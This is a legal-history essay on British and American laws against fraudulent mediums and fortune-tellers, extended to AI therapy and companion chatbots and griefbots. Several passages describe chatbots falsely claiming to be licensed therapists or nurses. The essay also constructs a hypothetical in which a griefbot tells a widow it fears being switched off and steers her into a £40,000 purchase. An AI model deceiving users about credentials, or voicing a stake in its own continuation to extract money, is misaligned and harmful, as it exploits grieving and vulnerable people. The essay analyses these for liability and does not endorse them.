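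Worth went to the police the next day, and on 19 January he returned with a War Reserve constable named Cross. When a white form appeared, Cross leapt at the curtains while Worth switched on a torch. They testified that Duncan was standing barefoot, pushing thin white material towards the floor. Cross got hold of it, but somebody pulled it away into the audience. He asked Worth whether he had it, and Duncan answered, "Of course it has gone; it had to go somewhere." The police never found the cloth. Several women in the audience asked the inspector to search them, but he declined.

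The usual charge was under the Vagrancy Act, but the prosecutors thought its three-month sentence too light. For the ordinary fraud offence, obtaining money by false pretences, they would have had to prove that Worth paid because he believed Duncan could make spirits appear. The defence could have replied that he had simply paid for admission to an evening at which anything might happen, and Bechhofer Roberts thought this could well have led to an acquittal. Under the Witchcraft Act, they did not have to prove that anyone had believed Duncan. The indictment also included false pretences and public mischief, but the jury considered only the first of its seven counts, a conspiracy by Duncan, her agent Frances Brown and the Homers to pretend to conjure up the dead.

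The trial opened at the Old Bailey on 23 March 1944 and ran for more than seven days. Homer gave evidence, and the defence called 44 other witnesses. At least 26 of them had not attended the séances in the indictment and described what Duncan had shown them in other years. Three of the defendants, including Duncan, did not testify. Her counsel, Charles Loseby, said that she had been in a trance and knew nothing about what happened.

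Loseby offered instead to have Duncan give the jury a demonstration. The judge, Sir Gerald Dodson, refused. He said she would stand condemned if no spirit came, and he later compared the idea to trial by ordeal. On the last day he asked the jurors whether they wanted a demonstration, and they said no. They convicted all four defendants in 24 minutes. Dodson called it a case of "plain dishonesty" and sentenced Duncan to nine months in prison and Brown to four. He bound the Homers over for two years, which meant they would not be punished if they behaved.

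Three judges heard the appeal in June. Loseby mainly argued that "conjuration" in the 1735 Act meant dealing with evil spirits, and nobody had suggested that Albert was evil. Lord Caldecote, the Lord Chief Justice, replied by pointing to the wording of the earlier Acts. James I's Act had specified "evil and wicked" spirits, but the 1735 Act replaced that phrase with "any kind of conjuration" and did not mention evil. A court would also have had no way to tell a good spirit from a bad one.

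Caldecote asked whether jurors at the proposed demonstration would have been allowed to handle the ectoplasm, the substance Spiritualists believed came out of a medium's body, or would have had to rely on what they saw in the dark. Even a successful séance in March would not have shown what had happened in January. The court dismissed every appeal.

Caldecote also said that the prosecution had to prove that these four people pretended to call up the dead, not that the dead cannot be called up. Together with Dodson's remark on dishonesty, this means that Duncan's conviction depended on evidence of a trick, even though the statute could also catch honest believers. Her case is therefore a weak example of the injustice Spiritualists later used it to illustrate.

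### The naval secrets story

A popular account holds that the authorities prosecuted Duncan to silence her before D-Day. In November 1941 a German submarine sank the battleship HMS *Barham*, and the government delayed announcing the loss. Duncan is supposed to have produced the spirit of one of the sailors. Hickman tells the story as fact and says the authorities fell back on the Witchcraft Act because they could not prove espionage.

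The story has some basis. After the verdict, the Chief Constable of Portsmouth told the judge about a 1941 report that Duncan had foretold the loss of a warship long before it became public. The jury had not heard this. The barristers' magazine Counsel doubts that it explains the prosecution, since the families already knew of the sinking and officials who feared a leak would probably not have waited until 1944 to investigate. The case also began with Worth's complaint, and the lawyers had ordinary reasons for choosing the 1735 Act. The report may have made the police more eager to pursue her, but there's no good evidence that it started the case.

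### Official restraint

By then the government was already telling the police to enforce the law more selectively. After a deputation of Spiritualists visited the Home Office in July 1943, Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, wrote to chief constables telling them to prosecute only when the public had complained, or when there was enough evidence that a person was "an impostor or was taking money". Read literally, "taking money" would still have covered every professional medium. The Duncan prosecution followed within months. In 1945 the Home Office told the police to consult the Director of Public Prosecutions before taking a medium to court.

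Morrison would not change the Act itself. He told MPs that it was not "archaic or obsolete" and that it penalised fraudulent pretences (Hansard, 1944). MPs had complained that police in Altrincham used it to try to stop a Spiritualist meeting that October. Morrison replied that the police had not tried to ban the meeting, which had gone ahead, and that money had come up because magistrates had to approve the Sunday opening of the hall.

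Restraint seems to have worked for mediums, but less well for everyone else. In 1949 the police prosecuted 39 people under the Vagrancy Act for fortune-telling and similar practices, 21 of them in the Metropolitan Police area, according to Hansard. Chuter Ede, Morrison's successor, said that recent cases involved palmists and fortune-tellers with fixed premises, not mediums or the gipsies on Epsom Downs. Unlike mediums, palmists had no national union or sympathetic MPs, though the same sentence of the Act covered both.

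Officials also kept the 1735 Act in reserve. In 1950 prosecutors charged Charles Botham with false pretences. He had persuaded a widow to put sums of about £1,000 and £500 on a chair so that her husband's spirit could dematerialise the notes and give the money to medical charities, then put the notes in his wallet. The prosecutors added two conjuration counts in case the widow insisted that she still believed in the spirit. Because she had lost her savings, the jury could convict him of ordinary fraud and never had to decide the conjuration counts.

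Spiritualists objected that a believer could not defend herself under either Act. They also resented police sending agents to request the act that was then prosecuted. One MP asked how an ordinary jury could judge a medium whom the court would not allow to demonstrate. Another, Leslie Hale, who was solicitor to the Spiritualists' national union, accepted that Dodson had probably been right to refuse a demonstration, but still objected that Duncan's jurors presumably did not share the beliefs they were judging. Dowding wanted mediums to be able to work "by right, instead of by favour which is capable of being withdrawn".

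Lord Simon, a former Home Secretary with no faith in mediums, made the best case for repeal. He said that recent practice had done little harm, but that it was wrong to keep a wide law in force and then arrange not to apply it as written. The Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951 repealed the 1735 Act and required proof of intent to deceive.

### The American fortune-telling cases

Many American towns had similar bans, often broader than the British ones. Judges struck several of them down under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, a ground unavailable to British courts. The amendment prevents governments from restricting speech, with limited exceptions, and a prediction is still speech when it is sold.

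Azusa, California, banned charging a fee for a long list of arts, including astrology, palmistry and mediumship. In *Spiritual Psychic Science Church v. City of Azusa* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that the ordinance violated the free-speech clause of the state constitution. The city argued that fortune-telling was inherently fraudulent. The court replied that some fortune-tellers believe what they say, and that a person who shares a sincere belief is giving an opinion, however doubtful. Charging for that opinion did not make it advertising, which has less protection. The five British judges had rejected the defence of sincere belief in 1921.

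A federal appeals court reached the same result about a Nebraska ban in *Argello v. City of Lincoln* (1998). The judges said that the city could prosecute fraud but could not decide for its citizens that a whole kind of advice was worthless. In *Nefedro v. Montgomery County* (2010), a fortune-teller could not get a business licence in Maryland. The county said that it was regulating only the payment and that anyone could still tell fortunes for free. Maryland's highest court disagreed, because a ban on being paid to speak burdens speech, and ordinary fraud law would protect customers while restricting less speech.

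These governments lost because they had banned the trade, whereas Chesterfield County in Virginia had only regulated it. Patricia Moore-King, who worked as "Psychic Sophie", had to get a permit, pass a background check, pay a special licence tax and work only in certain zones. In *Moore-King v. County of Chesterfield* (2013), the federal appeals court agreed that her readings were protected speech but upheld the rules. It reasoned that she gave personal advice to paying clients, much as a lawyer or doctor does, and that governments have more freedom to regulate such "professional speech".

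The Supreme Court rejected that category five years later in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a case about notices in pregnancy centres, and named *Moore-King* among the decisions that had relied on it. States can still regulate professional conduct that involves some speech and require certain factual disclosures. But requiring a licence to give advice does not by itself weaken the adviser's free-speech protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) the Court applied similar reasoning to a Colorado counsellor's challenge to the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. It held that the lower courts should have examined the law more strictly because her therapy consisted of talking. Chesterfield's tax and zoning rules might survive on other grounds, but *NIFLA* rejected the *Moore-King* court's main reason for upholding them.

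### Chatbots presented as therapists

The nearest modern equivalent to the old Acts is a group of American state laws on AI and mental health. Nevada's 2025 law forbids AI providers from claiming that a chatbot can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois went further in August 2025, banning anyone from offering or advertising therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and banning licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a $10,000 penalty. California's narrower law, in effect since January 2026, bars companies from using titles, letters or phrases that imply that a chatbot's health advice comes from a licensed person.

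These laws are easy to enforce in the way the 1735 Act was. An inspector can ask a chatbot whether it is a licensed psychologist and save the answer. Nobody has to show that a user believed the claim or that an employee intended it. That is a large advantage when a model may have learned the claim from its training data without anyone choosing it.

The Spiritualists' best objection also mostly does not apply to false credentials. No court could check whether Albert was a spirit, but anyone can look up a licence number. A chatbot that claims a licence is not expressing a religious belief, and its maker knows that the licence does not exist. British rules on professional titles usually still include a mental element. An unregistered person who uses the title "clinical psychologist" commits an offence only if they intend to deceive, and "therapist" and "counsellor" are not protected titles at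 all. A prosecutor would have trouble applying the intent requirement to software, and could not use the title rules against a chatbot that calls itself a therapist or counsellor.

The Illinois law shows how such a ban becomes too broad. It defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. "Improve" could cover a griefbot company that promises mourners some relief, or a general chatbot that helps a user calm down before an exam. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a chatbot that plays a priest may face less legal risk than one that plays a counsellor. This roughly reverses the position in 1824, when people were arrested for claiming spiritual powers.

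The ban can also exclude services that work. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, users with depression reported that their symptoms had fallen by about half on average, a much larger improvement than in a waitlist group that received no treatment. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and the researchers monitored the conversations. Still, a company selling an equally effective product directly to patients in Illinois would probably break the law even if it told them the truth about everything.

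Regulators will presumably ignore most marginal cases, so companies, somewhat like mediums after 1943, are safe as long as the current officials stay reasonable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so whether a state's ban survives may also depend partly on which laws the task force chooses to challenge.

### Companions for minors

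Bans on companion chatbots for children, by contrast, don't assume that anybody has lied. Their supporters worry about the 15-year-old who knows that her companion is software, and no rule against false claims would help her.

As of December 2026, these bans are still mainly proposals. The best known is the GUARD Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require companies to check users' ages and deny AI companions to anyone under 18. The same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill was so broad that it might amount to a total ban for minors, and instead signed a milder law on notices and suicide protocols.

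Newsom's objection has some force because the category is hard to define. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, 72 per cent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. Many general chatbots will play a character if a user asks, and a history lesson with a simulated Roman senator differs from a companion mainly in how often the pupil returns and why. A rule about personas would cover both. A rule about sustained emotional relationships would fit the harm better, but enforcing it would mean examining the conversations, so violations would no longer be easy to prove, which is what makes a ban attractive.

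A seller can check a user's age, whereas a Victorian medium had no way to know which of her sitters were especially credulous. In November 2025, after lawsuits from bereaved parents and before a statute required it, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Because the company adopted this restriction voluntarily, it can also withdraw it.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

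An American court reviewing any of these laws will have to decide how far the fortune-telling cases apply to software. The first important ruling came in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, including one based on a heroine from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, another presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist.

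Character Technologies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on free-speech grounds. It relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech, which they have even if the software has no rights of its own. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She let most of the case go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

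There are good arguments both for and against protecting chatbot conversations as speech. The judges in *Azusa* protected fortune-tellers partly because they might be sharing a sincere belief, and a company does not usually share its chatbot's stated beliefs. But people write the chatbot's character and decide how it should talk, and readers value novels and games without asking whether the narrator is sincere. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and did not consider games less protected because they are interactive. If chatbot conversations are like games, courts would probably strike down a general ban on companion chatbots for minors. A ban limited to sexual conversations would be more likely to survive, since in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites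 to check users' ages.

False claims to be a therapist are easier to ban under either answer. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal, whatever the reason. But the leading opinion accepted that governments may punish false claims made to obtain money or something else of value. A company whose chatbot invents a licence while charging for the conversation fits that description. California's rule is close to that example. The broader part of Illinois's law, which also stops a company from honestly offering a chatbot for therapy, is much closer to the Azusa ordinance.

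## Laws that require proof of dishonesty

The *Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951* punished only dishonest mediums, as spiritualists had asked. It became law on 22 June 1951 and applied in England, Wales and Scotland until new consumer regulations replaced it on 26 May 2008. Claiming to hear from the dead was not in itself an offence. A prosecutor had to show that the medium was lying or using a trick, and that somebody had paid.

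### What a prosecutor had to prove

Section 1 of the *Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951* applied to anyone who purported to act as a spiritualistic medium or to use telepathy, clairvoyance or similar powers. It was an offence to do so with intent to deceive, which meant wanting other people to believe something the person did not, or to use "any fraudulent device" while doing so. In either case, the prosecutor did not have to find a customer who had been fooled.

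The Act's wording on devices gave prosecutors something easier to prove than a state of mind. William Roy's wrist loudspeaker would have been enough, whatever he believed about spirits. This worried the Labour MP Reginald Sorensen, who was sympathetic to Spiritualism but did not believe in it. In the last Commons debate on the Bill (Hansard, 1951), he pointed out that people often deceive themselves, and that someone with an obsession may use methods that seem innocent to her but fraudulent to everyone else. Nobody answered him. A court would probably have read "fraudulent" as requiring dishonesty anyway, but the Act did not make this explicit.

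The medium also had to have acted for reward. It did not matter who received the money, and the final wording covered any "other valuable thing" as well as cash. George Deer, another Labour MP, raised an awkward case for this clause. According to Hansard, he told the House about a séance he had attended as a young man in north Lincolnshire, where the medium gave only warnings and gloom. Afterwards the man went into an anteroom and sold pills, potions and salves to ward off the dangers the spirits had described. Deer asked whether he had been paid for the séance or for the pills. Thomas Brooks replied that the Bill was meant to stop exactly this, but he did not say which part of the wording covered it.

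Free AI personas raise Deer's question again, because the company may earn money from advertisements or from upgrades that the persona recommends. The 1951 wording might have covered both, since it did not specify who had to pay. The sceptic Tony Youens believed that mediums avoided prosecution by charging for the hire of the room and giving the sitting free. The 1951 wording would also have covered this practice, because rent that a customer pays only to get the sitting is surely money paid "in respect of" the sitting.

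In England and Wales, prosecutions required the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Scotland needed no such rule, because a public official, the procurator fiscal, already controlled prosecutions there. Chuter Ede, the Home Secretary, wanted the safeguard because he thought religious and personal prejudice might too easily lead to a prosecution. Reginald Paget, a Labour MP and barrister, objected that it let an official decide guilt in place of a jury, and that the High Court could order the Director to act whenever there was enough evidence. David Weitzman, also a lawyer, pointed out that anyone could still charge a medium with ordinary false pretences under the Larceny Act 1916 without the Director's consent.

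The Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951 raised the penalties. Lord Dowding explained in the Lords debate, recorded in Hansard, that the old Acts had allowed at most a year in prison and a £25 fine, whereas a jury conviction under the new Act could bring two years and £500. A magistrate could impose four months or £50. Parliament chose four months instead of the Vagrancy Act's three because a defendant who faced more than three months could insist on a jury.

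The Act exempted anything done solely for entertainment. Palmists and ordinary fortune-tellers remained subject to the Vagrancy Act 1824, under which sincere belief was no defence.

### Whether ordinary fraud law was enough

Paget wanted to repeal the old Acts and put nothing in their place. He said the country already had a law against obtaining money by false pretences, and he distrusted any Bill that advanced freedom by creating a crime. He thought the new offence was badly defined and might catch the Piddingtons, an Australian couple with a mind-reading stage act. He also remembered one Spiritualist newspaper defending a medium as genuine while another denounced him as a fraud, and he expected rival factions to use it against each other.

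Brooks, himself a Spiritualist, had already conceded to MPs that he understood the ordinary law to be sufficient, but he was glad of a special offence "if only to mark our special detestation" of this kind of fraud. The Spiritualists needed to repair their reputation, and a heavy penalty for impostors helped to show that they were not impostors themselves.

Leslie Hale, the Spiritualists' solicitor, had a more practical answer. To prove false pretences, a prosecutor had to show that the victim handed over money because he believed the lie. But the witness was usually someone the police had sent to collect evidence, and the defence could always tell him, "You were not deceived." Helen Duncan's prosecutors had used the Witchcraft Act partly because of this problem. The 1951 offence removed it by depending on the medium's intent rather than the victim's belief, so a constable who believed nothing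 could still give evidence about what she did.

So Hale was right about cases that rested on undercover witnesses, and Paget about cases with a real victim. The victim in a case that summer was Lady Florence Wilson, the 70-year-old widow of a former Conservative MP, whom Charles Botham had persuaded to hand banknotes to the spirits. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Jail For Medium For Securing £2000 By False Pretenses* (1950) reported that Botham had held séances for her for many years and that she believed her husband spoke through him. Speaking as her husband, he told her that the spirits would use the money mainly to cure leprosy. Botham admitted taking some of it, but said he had kept it "for use by the spirit people".

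The jury convicted him on three charges of false pretences. Sir Gerald Dodson, who had tried Duncan, sent him to prison for 21 months and told him he had done Spiritualism a great disservice. The newspaper put the total at £2,000, about £500 more than the sums Ede reported to MPs. The third charge may account for the difference.

Ordinary law worked because Botham had lied about where the banknotes went, a claim that others could check. If he had simply charged Lady Wilson £2,000 for her husband's messages, the jurors would have had to decide whether he believed the messages were genuine, and he might well have been acquitted.

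### How often prosecutors used the Act

No government seems to have kept a continuous count. In 1979 a Home Office minister said that the authorities had proceeded against five people in 1971–74 and 1976–77, but had no information for 1975 (Hansard, 1979). In 1988 another minister could not give the number of convictions (Hansard, 1988). The best figures, from a written answer in Hansard by Baroness Blatch, a Home Office minister, show six prosecutions in England and Wales between 1980 and 1995, one each in 1984, 1985, 1986, 1990, 1991 and 1992. Five ended in conviction, with none recorded for 1985. Some later accounts wrongly give five prosecutions, all successful.

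That makes eleven cases in the 22 years for which there are figures, an average of one every two years. This is far fewer than the 39 Vagrancy Act prosecutions in 1949 alone, but those were against palmists and the like, so the comparison is loose.

One explanation for the shortage of prosecutions is that there was little fraud. Dowding told the Lords that deliberate cheating was a tiny percentage of what mediums did, and that honest mistakes were much more common. Lord Perth, who spoke as a Roman Catholic, replied that he had heard fraud was spreading considerably. Neither gave any figures. Roy went back to work after publishing his confession, while the Act was in force, which suggests that a shortage of prosecutions is poor evidence of honesty.

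Another possibility is that dishonesty was hard to prove. The five convictions out of six don't rule this out, because the Director would presumably have refused consent in weak cases, and nobody published a count of his refusals. The third possibility is that customers seldom complained. Some felt comforted, others were embarrassed, and some presumably went on believing, as the prosecutors had feared Lady Wilson might. The Act allowed the police to look for cases without waiting for complaints, but the Home Office had encouraged restraint since 1943.

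The most likely explanation seems to be that there were few complaints and the Director was cautious. Cases like Botham's may also have continued but been counted in the statistics for ordinary deception, where they can't be identified. If so, Paget was right about which law would be used against fraudulent mediums. By 1979 the government was treating his question as open again. The minister said that whether Britain needed the offence was a matter for the Law Commission, the official law reform body, as part of its work on conspiracy to defraud. When Lord Lester asked whether the Act was obsolete (Hansard, 1996), Blatch replied that there had been few prosecutions but that it provided a safeguard against people "who exploit the credulity of others". No figures exist for how many people the Act deterred.

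### Sincerity and truth in *United States v. Ballard*

A jury deciding whether a medium believed her own messages would naturally ask first whether the messages were true. In the same spring as the Duncan trial, American judges considered whether a jury may ask this.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballard* (1944) concerned the "I Am" movement. Its founder, Guy Ballard, had claimed to be a divine messenger who passed on the words of "ascended masters", including Saint Germain. Prosecutors charged his widow Edna, his son Donald and others with mail fraud, alleging that they had made eighteen claims they knew to be false, including that the family had cured hundreds of people.

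The trial judge told the jurors to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed that Jesus had appeared and dictated some of the movement's writings, not whether he really had, and they convicted. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the prosecutors should have had to prove that at least some of the claims were untrue. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning by five votes to four. Justice William Douglas wrote that "Men may believe what they cannot prove", and that if juries could rule on these doctrines, they could also rule on the miracles of the New Testament.

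The Court settled only that a jury may not judge the truth of a religious belief. The Ballards had also argued that a jury could not judge their sincerity, but the majority sent the case back without deciding that point. Later courts have generally let juries judge sincerity. In 1946 the Supreme Court threw out the indictment, and with it the convictions, because officials had kept women off the juries.

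Justice Robert Jackson did not see how prosecutors could prove that the Ballards knew their claims were false if they were barred from proving that the claims were false. He thought the best evidence that someone lied about an event is that it never happened. Jackson considered the movement humbug but would still have dismissed the charges. Its followers might be getting the comfort they paid for, and he believed the worst harm was to their minds, which the Constitution did not let prosecutors address. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, who would have upheld the convictions, said that a state of mind is a fact like any other. If a defendant claimed to have shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a particular day, Stone saw no reason why the government could not prove that the defendant had never been there.

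Jackson's objection is strong for private visions, which leave no evidence either way, but weaker for mediums, since a jury could have convicted Roy on the evidence of his card index without considering whether spirits exist. Jackson did accept prosecuting a preacher who says that donations will build a church and spends them on himself. Botham's promise about leprosy was the same kind of claim.

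American courts still cite the case. Go Syfert's *United States v. Ballard*, an online citation record, lists a 2025 appeal in which James Huntsman, a former Mormon, accused his church of misleading him about how it funded a shopping centre. The judges examined the church's statements about its finances, much as Jackson would have allowed, and found no misrepresentation.

Most AI persona services make no religious claim, so a court can examine both whether a statement was true and whether anyone at the company believed it. *Ballard* would matter if a company told its customers that spirits speak through a language model. An American jury could then use the company's internal emails to decide whether the people selling the service believed the claim, but not whether the claim was true.

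### *Lyon v Home* and undue influence

Neither the 1951 Act nor *Ballard* helps a customer if the medium cannot be proved dishonest. In 1868 a London court gave a widow her fortune back without having to decide whether her medium was sincere.

Before Jane Lyon's husband Charles died in 1859, he told her that a change would come in seven years and that they would meet. She took this to mean that she would die in 1866. That year a photographer told her that she could meet Charles without dying if she became a Spiritualist, and sent her to Daniel Dunglas Home, the most famous medium of the day. *Spirit-Rapping Extraordinary*, an 1868 newspaper report of the hearing, gives her account of the visits. At the first, on 3 October 1866, the table rapped out a message of love from Charles. At a later visit, Charles announced that Daniel was to be her son.

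On 10 October she went to the Bank of England and transferred £24,000 of stock to Home. She then made a will leaving him everything. In December she transferred another £6,700, in January she settled £30,000 on him while keeping the interest for her lifetime, and in February she added £2,290. In under five months she had given away more than two-fifths of her fortune of nearly £150,000.

Home's solicitor drew up the documents, and no solicitor acted for her. Two of the deeds declared that she was giving freely and without any influence from Home.

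Home's account was different. The Spectator's *Spiritual Powers*, written before the judgment, reported his evidence that Mrs Lyon had offered him £1,000 a year and that, when he disliked the idea, she threw her arms round him and said it should be just as he liked. He did not deny that the spirits had influenced her, but said that they came without his doing anything and that he had "no control over them whatever". The magazine found Mrs Lyon robust, business-like and clear-headed under cross-examination, which made it all the stranger that she had given a fortune to a man she had met four times.

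The judge, Vice-Chancellor Giffard, decided for her, and Home had to give back the £60,000, as the Grey River Argus reported that August. Giffard found much of her evidence untrue, but the law required Home to justify the gifts.

Undue influence is the rule by which a court cancels a gift or contract obtained through abuse of trust or dependence. A claimant can prove the pressure directly, but she rarely has to. She can instead show that she placed trust and confidence in the recipient and that the gift was too large to explain by ordinary motives such as affection or charity. The recipient must then prove that the claimant decided freely and understood what she was doing, usually by showing that she had independent advice. For some relationships, including a religious adviser and a follower, the law assumes the trust without evidence.

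This is why Home's paperwork failed, and why Lyon's clear head did not help his defence. Home's own lawyer wrote the declaration that nobody had influenced her, so it was not evidence of independent advice, and it may suggest that somebody expected a dispute. The court was not asking whether she was foolish or confused, and it did not have to find that Home had faked the raps.

The rule returns money but does not punish the medium or prevent séances with other clients. It is of little use for small sums, such as the 12 shillings that Duncan's sitters paid, because payments of that size need no special explanation. It also requires a claimant who has stopped believing, has kept enough money to sue and is willing to describe her séances in open court.

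### Whose intent counts when software speaks

The offence of obtaining money by false pretences and the 1951 Act are no longer in force. Prosecutors now have the Fraud Act 2006, which came into force on 15 January 2007. Mondaq's *The Fraud Act 2006* calls it the most radical change in criminal fraud law since 1968. According to the law firm Duncan Lewis, the main difference is that the old offences depended on what the victim did or believed, while the new ones depend on what the defendant did and represented. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain money or property or to cause somebody else to lose it. The representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The maximum sentence is ten years.

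Hale's problem therefore does not arise, because an investigator who knows that a persona is software can still give evidence of the messages it sent him. The words "or might be" also make the Fraud Act stricter than the 1951 Act towards a seller who does not disclose his doubts, though the prosecutor must still prove dishonesty.

A language model cannot stand trial because it isn't a person or a company, so a court would have to find a human being who was responsible for its words and knew they were false. This is easy when someone uses the persona as a tool. A man who clones a dead husband's voice and types its requests for money is doing what Botham did. It is nearly as easy when an employee has written the lie into the persona's hidden instructions, because the employee is then making the claim through the software, much as a letter-writer makes a claim on paper.

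Dishonesty is hardest to prove when a model's false statement comes from its training and nobody chose the words. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. It decided what the parties had known by asking what the programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, because its author can predict what it will do, but the engineers who train a language model cannot list in advance what it will tell a grieving customer.

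A court could ask instead what people at the company knew about the persona's general behaviour. If managers read complaints that it was claiming to be a nurse, and left it alone because customers stayed longer, they knew that the next customer would probably be told the same lie. A prosecutor could argue that they made a false representation in every conversation after that. A defence lawyer would reply that failing to correct software is not making a statement. English courts have not yet decided between these arguments. Managers could not protect themselves by refusing to look, because the criminal law generally treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as knowledge.

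Convicting a company used to be difficult, because prosecutors had to prove the guilt of someone at the very top. Since December 2023, a fraud by a senior manager acting within their authority can count as the company's own. Since September 2025, a large organisation also commits an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. Both rules make it easier to convict a company for an employee's fraud, but neither applies if nobody knew of the deception, because then nobody committed fraud.

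Civil law does not always require proof of dishonesty. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it needed to find only carelessness. It is therefore fairly easy to attribute a chatbot's words to a company, but harder to attribute dishonesty to it.

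The 1951 Act's rule against fraudulent devices, which worried Sorensen, is probably the part that best suits AI, because it lets a court examine equipment rather than a person's state of mind. A modern version could forbid particular features, such as an instruction to deny being software, and an investigator could prove a breach by producing the instruction. But the rule would miss a persona that had learned to deceive users without such an instruction, and intent is also hardest to find in that case.

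### Gifts made through a persona

Undue influence avoids this problem because the claimant does not have to prove dishonesty. English courts do not seem to have applied it to a gift made through a chatbot, and a company could reasonably object that the claimant had not placed the necessary trust in the company. A widow who confides in an imitation of her husband trusts her memory of him and may hardly know the company's name.

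Mrs Lyon's trust was largely in Charles, and the instructions came in his name. Giffard held Home responsible for them because they came through him and he kept the money. Home claimed that he did not control the raps, and a company would say almost the same about its model's output, but the claim did not help him. In the older case of *Bridgeman v Green* (1757), the court held that even an innocent person cannot keep a gift produced by someone else's undue influence. A judge would still have to accept either that software can exert undue influence or that the influence is really the company's. The second seems easier to accept.

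Suppose Joan, who is 74, pays £15 a month for a griefbot built from her late husband Peter's letters. She talks to it every evening and has started asking it about money. In February it begins telling her that it is afraid of being switched off and that she could keep it "for good". In May she spends £40,000 of her £95,000 savings on the company's "permanent preservation" package. The company never planned to switch the griefbot off while she paid her subscription, and nobody had told the model to suggest that it would.

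A fraud charge depends mainly on when someone at the company found out about the lie. Joan has always known that Peter is software, so the lie concerns the switching-off. If the head of product learned in March that personas were frightening customers in this way, saw that sales of the package had risen and chose to change nothing, a prosecutor has a suspect with a motive. The case could extend to the company if he counts as a senior manager. If nobody noticed until June, there is no fraud, even though Joan was told the same thing and lost the same amount.

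A claim of undue influence doesn't depend on those dates. Joan would show that she relied on the persona's advice and that the payment calls for an explanation. The company would say that this was a purchase, not a gift. But £40,000 would pay for more than 220 years of her subscription, so the price needs explaining too. The company would then have to prove that she decided freely. A ticked box confirming that nobody had influenced her would help it about as little as the deeds helped Home. A meeting with her own solicitor, without Peter on her phone, would help far more. The company would keep the £15 a month, because that bought what Joan meant to buy at an ordinary price.

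Her family would be in a weaker position if she had left the company £40,000 in her will. The burden of proof shifts for gifts made during a person's lifetime, but anyone who challenges a will for undue influence has traditionally had to prove coercion. In 2025 the Law Commission recommended letting courts infer undue influence from suspicious circumstances in wills too.

Joan would also have to act fairly soon. Mrs Lyon was in court fourteen months after her last transfer. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had given her property to a religious sisterhood waited about six years after leaving it before she sued. The judges thought the gifts had been open to challenge, but most held that she had waited too long. The product itself might make Joan delay, because suing the company would probably mean losing the voice she talks to every evening.

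## Consumer protection law

Joan can get her £40,000 back only by suing, and a prosecutor can bring a fraud case only by finding somebody who knew about the lie. Under consumer protection law, a public authority can act before any customer complains, and for most breaches it does not have to show what anyone at the company intended. British mediums have worked under this kind of law since 26 May 2008, when *The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008* repealed the *Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951*.

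### The end of the 1951 Act

The British government changed the law on séances as a side effect of implementing European consumer law. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) created a single set of rules on how businesses treat consumers, because differences between national laws made cross-border trade costly. Member states had to meet the directive's standard and, with some exceptions such as financial services, could not keep stricter rules of their own, an approach lawyers call maximum harmonisation.

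Officials therefore had to review existing statutes. James Baker (2008), writing for the law firm Osborne Clarke, counted four Acts that were repealed in full and another 36 that were repealed in part. The repealed provisions included a 1914 rule against mislabelling Madeira wine and a 1958 rule against falsely claiming that goods were made by disabled people.

Although the 1951 Act required intent to deceive and the directive did not, the Act was stricter in one way, which helps explain its repeal. A medium who meant to deceive was guilty even if the deception was unlikely to change any customer's decision. Under the directive, authorities must assess a practice case by case unless it is on the single list of practices that are always unfair, and false mediumship is not on that list.

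Under the 1951 Act, a medium who had never tested his claims ran less legal risk than a double-glazing salesman. After May 2008 the same rules applied to both. Baker thought the Act protected sellers more than buyers and in effect allowed mediums to lie to their customers. This is too strong, since Charles Botham went to prison under the ordinary law of false pretences.

The government had planned to make the change on 6 April 2008. In Hansard's *Consumers* (2008), the minister said it was delayed because the final drafting took too long and businesses needed twelve weeks to prepare. Britain has been free to bring back a special law on mediums since the end of 2020, when EU rules stopped applying there. Parliament instead rewrote the general rules through the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose provisions on unfair trading took effect on 6 April 2025.

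### Humanists, mediums and the burden of proof

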